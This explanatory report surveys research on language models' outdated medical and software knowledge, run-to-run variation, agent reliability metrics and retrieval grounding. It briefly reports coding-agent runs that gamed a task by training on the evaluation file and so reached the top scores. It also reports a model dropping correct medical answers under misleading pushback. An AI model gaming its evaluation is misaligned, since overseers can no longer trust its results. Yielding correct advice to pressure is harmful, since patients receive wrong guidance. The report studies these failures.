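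A model's weights have no label marking which version of a fact is current, although they may contain indirect signs. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six older open models on 3,511 questions about positions and ownership that change hands, such as who coaches a football club in a given year. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to detect whether the answer had changed since training. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier ranked the changed one higher 83–95% of the time. A model cannot contain news from after its training, so the classifier probably picks up signs that a fact was due to change, such as how often a club replaces its coach. Drug doses change much less regularly, so the method may not work as well for them.

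Models also do not seem to answer every question as of the same date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small versions of OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts. Some answers were correct as of the models' cutoff, while others had been correct earlier but were out of date by then.

### Too new, never absorbed, or known but not used

Some facts are newer than the model's training data, such as the European blood-lead limit that Llama 3.1 missed. It can be hard to tell which facts are too new, because a model's real cutoff is often uncertain. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may state a cutoff that is too early and also hallucinate about events long after its real cutoff.

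Other changes happened before the cutoff, but the model never learned them, probably because too few documents mentioned them. This may explain many of the vulnerable library versions. A model can also learn that something changed without learning the details.

A model can also learn a new fact and still answer with the old one. In July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, mainly through mergers. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had learned about it, in that they usually named the right new province when the question mentioned the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, without mention of the reform or a date, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a post-reform month to the question raised this share to as much as 100%.

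The position of the date also mattered. Many chat products put today's date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses, GPT-6, reasoning before it answered, still named only the old province in at least 70% of its answers when the date was in the system prompt. When the question itself included an "as of" date, no answer from GPT-6 named only the old province, and the same was true for six of the seven other models tested with reasoning.

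The old addresses included districts that no longer exist, which may have prompted the old answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first 85–93% of the time when asked about places by their new names. A doctor who describes a patient using a superseded classification might likewise get superseded treatment advice, though the study covers only Vietnamese geography.

Some models had learned only the broad outline of the reform. DeepSeek's models and Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, gave the correct new province for roughly 70–80% of the places tested in merged provinces, but the correct new name for at most 4% of renamed wards, the smallest administrative units. A model with the same gap in medicine might state that a guideline had changed but be unable to give the new dose.

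### Questions from real guideline revisions

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, which tests models on points where a medical guideline contradicts its predecessor. They used language models to search more than 20,000 papers, link guidelines that the same organization had issued on the same topic, and extract the differences. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The models answered each question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

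| Share of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current advice | 70.7% | 71.1% | 45.0% | 54.9% |
| Outdated advice | 15.1% | 16.9% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Either of the two other wrong answers | 2.9% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| "I don't know" | 2.5% | 0% | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| Invalid | 8.9% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 chose the current advice almost five times as often as the outdated advice. But most of its wrong answers were outdated advice, which it chose about ten times as often as the average of the other two wrong options. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated advice less than four times as often as the average of the other two, so more of its errors seem to come from a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o gave a low share of outdated answers mostly because it often responded "I don't know."

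The questions also name the year of the guideline, which most people asking for medical advice would not do. If models handle medical knowledge the way they handle the Vietnamese addresses, they might give outdated answers more often when the question has no date.

Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data. The trials behind a guideline may also be published years before the guideline itself, so a model could learn some of the new advice early, which would make any drop at the cutoff less sharp.

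The models did much worse when asked what an earlier guideline had recommended. Their accuracy on historical guidance was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current guidance. GPT-5, for example, answered 37.7% of the historical questions correctly and 79.7% of the current ones. (The second figure is higher than in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers.)

This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that older guidance dominates because it appears more often. The "current" guideline in this test can date from as early as 2008, so other documents have often had years to repeat it. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget historical guidance during training. Models may also retain both versions without connecting them to the right years. In a separate test, the researchers asked about each version of a guideline for every year from 2000 to 2026.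 GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at about the right time in under 4% of cases, and 78% showed no coherent pattern.

Search tools helped only a little. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two agent systems that can search the medical literature, accuracy on current guidance changed by between −3.2 and +5.6 percentage points. The largest gain, 14.1 points, was for GPT-5 on historical guidance. In one case, the model answered incorrectly after the agent retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

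### Changed verdicts and invented old advice

Vladika and colleagues tested models for outdated knowledge using Cochrane's updated reviews. They turned 16,501 reviews into questions whose answers are "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The MedChangeQA set contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review. In 2011, for instance, there wasn't enough evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 a review had found that they may help, though perhaps only slightly.

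Few of these changes are complete reversals. The totals for each verdict imply that 237 questions went from "not enough information" to a firm answer, 160 went the other way, and only 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. Random guessing among the three verdicts would do so 33% of the time. Six models scored slightly better against the old verdicts than against the new ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored better against the new ones. These results are weak evidence that the models had memorized the old verdicts, since they may not have known the answers.

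The full set of questions provides better evidence of decay, because average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, even though the models' training data extended to 2023. Questions from newer reviews may also be harder, which could explain part of the decline. Adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result to the prompt raised the MedChangeQA scores of all five models tested this way, but the scores remained low.

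*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftMedQA, which tests whether models endorse current advice and reject outdated advice. The researchers took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. A language model then turned the two sets into 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the supposedly outdated advice. Its average was about 65%, compared with 50% for a model that endorsed everything.

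Ministral-8B, a small model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice. But its average score across outdated and current advice was no higher than 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. It seems mainly to have rejected more advice overall.

Wu and colleagues wrote the old versions themselves, so the models may never have seen them in training. A model that accepts one may just tend to agree with plausible medical statements, as models in other studies did with false sentences planted in discharge notes, so its acceptance doesn't show that it remembers superseded guidance.

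Wu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Retrieval grounding added the two most relevant current recommendations to the prompt, and preference tuning trained the model to favor the current version of each recommendation over the outdated one. The table shows how often a model endorsed both contradictory versions, as a share of the pairs where it endorsed at least one.

| | Ministral-8B | Llama 3 8B |
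|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34% | 45% |
| Retrieval grounding | 40% | 70% |
| Both remedies | 10% | 26% |

Retrieval alone made both models more contradictory. Preference tuning alone reduced Llama's contradiction rate slightly, to 43%. Combining the two methods worked best for all three models that received both, and gave them their best overall scores for endorsing current advice and rejecting outdated advice.

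However, the test conditions favored both remedies. The retrieval collection contained exactly the 195 recommendations in the test, and the researchers trained the models on the same recommendations until the models memorized them. The test used new scenarios but the same medical facts, so the results provide little evidence about how the models would handle a guideline revised after the tuning.

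### When the cutoff does matter

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* found a much sharper effect of the training cutoff than TempoMed-Bench did. It tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions based on differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data ended before the newer version, did significantly worse than models trained on later data. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%.

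The study attributes this improvement to more recent training data rather than model size. But the newer models are also better in general, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of recent data from that of general ability. Questions about advice that hadn't changed would have helped, because better reasoning should improve those answers too.

The two studies may be compatible. COVID-19 treatment was discussed so widely that the training data for a model trained after June 2023 probably included the new advice many times. A revised guideline for a rare disease gets far less coverage, and models may take years to reflect it. A recent training cutoff is therefore more reassuring for widely discussed changes than for obscure ones.

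### Library functions that change between versions

Software offers a cleaner test because a program can look up exactly which functions existed in each version of a library. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It calls a function stable if its name and parameters stayed the same in every version, and evolving if a later version added it, removed it or changed its parameters. Depending on the library, 33–71% of functions are evolving.

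The benchmark has about 124,000 questions. In some, the model must complete a missing call in real code from a project that uses a known version. In others, it must name a function from a description or list a function's parameters from memory. The 13 models had no tools and, in the main tests, did no extra reasoning before answering.

| Model | Average score, stable functions | Average score, evolving functions | Gap in points |
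|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |

Newer models have a smaller gap, but even the strongest models tested have one. The gap widens for the most recent library versions. The stable functions act as the control that the COVID-19 study lacked. Models score about equally well on them in old and new versions, so the decline isn't simply due to harder code in recent projects.

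The cutoff explains only part of this decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every version tested, yet their gaps still grow toward the newest versions. For models whose cutoffs fall within the period covered, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version existed when the models were trained. This matches the explanation for the gradual decline in medicine.

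Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy declined in much the same way. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, which share the same training data, had nearly parallel accuracy curves.

Telling a model which version the project used gave no measurable benefit. With reasoning turned on, the version number raised accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points. In Phan and Nguyen's test, by contrast, giving a date often recovered the right answer because the models already knew both versions of the map. The version number probably helps so little because models have not learned separate facts about each version of a library.

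Adding documentation raised code-completion accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The documentation was only a short description of what the missing function does, with the function's name and any mention of versions removed. The gain therefore shows that models can find a function once its purpose is clear, but not that they would use a changed parameter correctly after reading about it.

When models chose the wrong function, they usually picked another real function from the same version or invented one, rather than making an anachronistic call, meaning one that would be valid in a different version. Anachronism was more of a problem with parameters. When models listed the parameters of functions that had changed, typically 6–14% of those they listed belonged to another version. In real code the share was below 3%, possibly because models include only the parameters they are most confident about.

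Older models often used deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers have advised programmers to stop using. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chong Wang and colleagues, who found a deprecated usage rate of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. That study predates the models in the table above, so its result is better treated as historical.

### Why nothing prompts a lookup

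A coding agent usually consults documentation when its code fails or when it recognizes that it doesn't know something. With an outdated call, neither may happen. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) tracked 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still ran after the maintainers had announced the deprecation. The code may not break until a later upgrade, long after the agent has finished.

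Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and 16,444 PyTorch tasks that stated the required version. The model never used the tool, even though it could reason before answering. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for checking today's date. With reasoning turned off, five never used it, and the sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province every time.

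Elbadry and colleagues found that methods based on uncertainty were close to chance at detecting facts that had changed since training. A model can be just as confident about an old fact as about a current one, so a system that searches only when the model's confidence is low would miss many outdated answers.

Asking for caution in the prompt doesn't solve this either. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to choose safe library versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced vulnerabilities and compatibility problems.

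Medicine has even fewer signals that could prompt a lookup, since outdated advice never produces an error message.

### Old versions are still needed

Removing all outdated knowledge from a model would create new problems. A doctor may need to know what a guideline recommended in 2018 to understand why a patient received a certain drug, and a researcher needs it to interpret an old trial. Programmers often work on projects that depend on old versions of a library, and a function from the newest version could break them. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 lists of required libraries from public projects and found that many specified versions well behind the latest release.

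*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) proposes removing knowledge of deprecated functions from models, which would suit new projects better than old ones. Ideally, a model would know both the deprecated functions and their replacements, and when each applies.

Choosing the right version is easier in software than in healthcare because many projects record their library versions in a file, which an agent can read before it writes code. A patient's record rarely states which guideline a doctor followed. Current guidelines can also disagree, as the American and European limits for blood lead do, so the newest one is not always right for a particular patient.

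### Are newer models better?

Newer models are much better at applying clinical guidelines than older ones. *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines* (Khattak, Townend and Khan, 2026, *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*) tested 17 models on 201 clinical scenarios based on 43 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. It graded nearly 119,000 medication recommendations using the F1 score, which falls when a model recommends the wrong drugs or leaves out the right ones.

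The best model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 32.1%. The best from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 45.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 73.0%. All the most recent models in the study did better when given the latest recommendations. Even the best models did worse on patients with several conditions and occasionally suggested dangerous treatments.

These results suggest that models aren't permanently poor at following current guidance, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from newer knowledge. Some of it may have come from better reasoning, since OpenAI designed o1-preview to reason before answering, and choosing drugs for a complicated patient requires reasoning as well as recall. Supplying guidelines still helped, which suggests that gaps in knowledge remained. Supplying the text doesn't always close those gaps, however. *Large language models show systematic failures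 in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognize revisions more often than they fully incorporate them.

Current models also vary in how well they use what they know. In Phan and Nguyen's test, nine of the 13 Claude models knew about the Vietnamese reform. When the question included no date, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province about half the time, while the other seven did so at most 10% of the time. Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province first and then mentioned the change. Turning on reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning on, the share of Sonnet 5.5's answers that gave only the new province fell from 51% to 9%, and the model often named both provinces with the old one first.

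## Why does the same question get different answers?

A model can answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answers should be identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines reports sending the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers.

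Tiny differences in the server's arithmetic made the answers change. Answers also vary because most products pick tokens partly at random, because people word the same question differently, and because companies change their models without telling users.

Random sampling makes even a fairly confident model's answers vary a lot. In the earlier example of three candidate doses with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, two people who ask the same question get the same dose only 54% of the time (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10²). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises this to 83%.

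### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

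Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that answers vary because a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they arrive. Repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result every time, and the standard software for running language models avoids operations that depend on which calculation finishes first.

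The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A server groups requests into batches, and its software divides the additions among the chip's processors in a way that is fast for that batch size. In a large batch, each processor can work through a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum into parts and then combines them, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The same set of requests would produce the same answers again, but users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

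These differences change the text only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the text before it, so answers that differ in one token can differ in many later ones.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting three of the model's operations (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the new code cuts 1,000 items into pieces of a fixed size, three of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces that keeps the chip busiest. With these changes, all 1,000 answers in the test were identical. But in a separate test with a smaller model, the new code took about 60% longer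 to process 1,000 requests (42 seconds instead of 26).

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time.

Only the server's operator can turn on such a mode, and it does not guarantee the same output on different hardware or a different software version. Agents also vary for other reasons, such as the timing of the tools they use. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. One agent's score at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

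### Changes that users cannot see

*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that model updates are not always visible to users and can change the results of identical prompts. Specifying an exact model name only partly protects against this. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a study of coding agents, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) specified exact model names but had no record of which build of each model the hosting company was running.

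The software around a model changes too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one unchanged model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the program that runs it as a coding agent, to measure how the program affects the quality of the work. A hospital that tests a tool in March therefore can't assume that the results still hold in September, even if the product and the model have the same names.

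### Asking about the same patient again

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* presented models with four hospital cases that have no clear right answer, five times each. Individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. Doctors also disagree about these cases, but a doctor who asks a model once gets no sign that its next recommendation might differ.

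Models are more consistent when questions have a definite answer. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* repeated questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, in separate sessions with ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On single-choice questions, the models gave consistent answers about 93–95% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, consistency fell to 72–84%, probably because two answers can differ in more ways when several options can be correct.

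Measured consistency varies widely between studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise on cancer treatment, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The studies covered different cancers, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

A model can get nearly the same score each time it takes an exam while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question exam on radiation and cancer biology five times and always got between 201 and 208 questions right, but it changed 21–33% of its responses from one attempt to the next. The score stayed stable because roughly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A patient whose question was among those that changed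 from right to wrong would still get a wrong answer.

### Describing the same patient differently

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice changes when only the description of a patient changes. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound anxious and unsure, or made the language more colorful and emotional. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral.

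GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original descriptions (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colorful. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 15.9 points. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording the descriptions often made this worse.

A colorful description might also make a patient seem sicker, which could justify different advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewording, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for MedGemma 27B, but by 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they are consistent,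 because the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians' majority recommendation didn't change.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, so a different answer after the patient's gender or emotional tone is changed doesn't by itself show that the model treats women differently from men, or emotional patients differently from calm ones. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions. Paraphrasing one sentence, with the gender left alone, changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

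They also reanalyzed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina and colleagues had found models more sensitive than people to changes in gender and tone. When they compared each change with a paraphrase of similar length, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The earlier study did not include a neutral paraphrase, so its results could partly reflect sensitivity to any rewording. This weakens the evidence of bias, but the finding is still worrying for patients, since about one answer in seven changed after a paraphrase that should have made no difference.

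Changing the answer options can also lower accuracy. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell substantially. This suggests that models partly rely on recognizing a familiar answer, although the altered questions are also harder because a model has to rule out every other option.

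Answers change most over the course of a conversation. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and Eiras (2025) challenged models' answers to medical exam questions over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5% in the worst condition. The challenges were deliberately misleading, so ordinary conversations should reduce accuracy less, but a worried patient may well dispute correct advice.

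In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), 15 models diagnosed the same cases from a complete record and from a simulated consultation. Accuracy dropped sharply in the consultations and varied with the patient's education, fluency and occupation. Part of the drop comes from having to ask for facts that the record supplies, but resident physicians in matched consultations were nearly twice as accurate as the models and used fewer turns, so the right questions could have elicited the necessary information.

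Coding agents seem less sensitive to rewording on average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) altered coding tasks without changing their meaning and ran each version 20 times. Only 14 of 432 comparisons showed a statistically clear change in success, which is no more than chance could produce. However, success rates on a few tasks fell by 35 to 50 points. Success on two of the tasks fell in seven of eight configurations, so the effect on those two is probably real. The changes also raised agents' costs in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 25%.

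### Measuring repeated success

Programmers have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that is right nine times out of ten is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

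To estimate pass^2, the chance that an agent succeeds in both of two attempts at a task, researchers run each task a fixed number of times and count the pairs in which both attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for that task is 60%. Researchers average over tasks only after this step, because agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^2 scores.

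| Tasks with an average success rate of 90% | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% succeed half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all k attempts, averaged across tasks. It falls as k grows only because of tasks the agent completes some of the time, since tasks it always or never completes have the same result however often they are repeated. Raising the average success rate to the power k treats every task as equally difficult, so it gives the lowest pass^k possible for that average.

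In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked whether each run changed the right records and nothing else. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 58.3%, but its outcome varied on only 129 tasks. It completed 231 tasks all 20 times and 147 tasks never. If all tasks were equally difficult, its chance of completing a given task all 20 times would be about 0.002%.

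| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |

(Most of the published pass^20 figures are slightly higher, because the formula gives partial credit for tasks that an agent solved, say, 19 times.)

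GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score but suit different uses. Kimi K3 solved nearly every task at least once, so someone who can check the result and try again would do better with it. If only one attempt is possible, the chance of success is about the same with either model, but users can find out in advance which tasks GPT-6 Astra handles reliably.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

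In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Models became better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and the newest ones broke fewer rules, but consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

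The measure of consistency partly explains this. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time is more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues chose a measure like this to keep reliability separate from accuracy. It can't show whether agents now succeed every time on more tasks, which is what most users care about.

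By that standard, Li and colleagues' results, which include newer models, are more encouraging. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the average success rate doubled, and the number of tasks solved on all 20 attempts more than tripled, from 70 to 241. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate fell by seven points, but the number of tasks solved every time rose from 128 to 231. Reliability therefore improved more than accuracy in both families, at least on these tasks. However, GPT-6 Astra also failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4.

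Progress is uneven, though. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on each multi-stage analytical task. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts.

For coding agents, the most detailed figures come from older open models. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5%, and solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% all five times. A single run is also a poor basis for comparing agents, because the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. An advertised improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck.

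Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same problem on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Six combinations of agent and model each attempted it 52 times. A typical combination's accuracy score varied more between identical runs (a standard deviation of 0.0107) than the average score differed between the best and worst combinations (0.0095). In comparisons based on three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations scored higher 28–44% of the time.

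### When variation helps

Variation helps a programmer who can test every attempt. If a model writes a correct function 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of including at least one correct function. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts improved the score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model from the same family.

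The method works only as well as the test used to score the runs. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Simply keeping the run with the best score would have risked choosing one of them, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the rule-breaking runs first. Even then, when tested on flights from a later year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain.

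Variation in medical advice is usually harmful because a doctor rarely has an equivalent test and a patient can follow only one treatment plan. Variation is also harmful when an agent acts before anyone checks. In Li and colleagues' study, two-thirds of failed attempts changed a record and ended normally, with no error in the last tool response, so a failed attempt often looked the same as a successful one.

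### The same wrong answer every time

Forcing a model to give identical answers doesn't make them correct. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong dose and 0.4 to the right one, a deterministic setup at temperature zero will always return the wrong dose. Disagreement between samples can be a sign of an error, but this setup removes that sign, so asking again will never reveal the problem.

Lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of coding tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero, so the effect depends on the model.

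A model can be perfectly consistent and still fail. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which asked coding agents to improve qualities of a program such as its speed, one agent running GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs. In medicine, *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* tested older models on the records of heart patients. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each recommended the same treatment for a given patient in all ten runs, yet both produced hallucinations.

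Identical output is still useful for investigating mistakes. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, engineers who can reproduce the answer exactly can change one part of the prompt at a time to see which part caused it.

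## Does giving the model current documents solve the problem?

The usual remedy for invented and outdated answers is retrieval grounding, in which a system looks up documents for each question and adds them to the prompt. This helps but does not make answers reliable. In a test on revised medical guidelines, the strongest model still gave clinically incorrect advice about 8% of the time, even with text from the new guideline in its prompt.

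### From index to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents, cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and builds an index that software can search quickly. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage. Many systems also use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

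A search can return only what the operator put in the index. Much of the medical literature is behind paywalls, so coverage depends partly on licensing contracts. The product review *OpenEvidence* lists the deals signed for this AI tool for clinicians by April 2026. They cover the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. A guideline from another publisher may well be missing. Splitting documents into passages also causes errors, because it can separate a recommendation from a following sentence that limits it to adults.

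Some products search for documents every time a user asks a question. Others let the model decide, and it may never search, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Cipollone and colleagues' PyTorch tasks. When the system does search, it turns the question into a query, which can leave out an important detail. If a doctor describes a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, and the query is just "pneumonia antibiotics", most of the results will be about patients who can take penicillin.

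The system then scores passages against the query and keeps the best few. With embeddings, a common score is the cosine similarity between the query's list of numbers, q, and the passage's list, d:

score = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show a weakness. If the query and a passage from the old guideline are both (0.6, 0.8), and a passage from the new guideline is (0.8, 0.6), the old passage scores 1.00 and the new one 0.96. The old guideline ranks first because its text is closer to the question, and the score doesn't include the date. An operator can add a rule that favors recent documents, but that would make the results worse for a programmer who needs the manual for an old version.

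Search ranking can also favor familiar material over the specialist document with the answer. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. Most tools missed smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture and chose better-known conditions such as diabetes. The guideline names smoking, but standard summaries give such points little emphasis, so a search that ranks summaries first could easily miss it.

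Next, the software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. If the passages include both the old and the new guideline, the model has to work out which one applies. It then writes the answer token by token, and what it learned in training still affects every token. It often produces the citation markers the same way, so a marker can point to a real document that doesn't support the sentence it follows.

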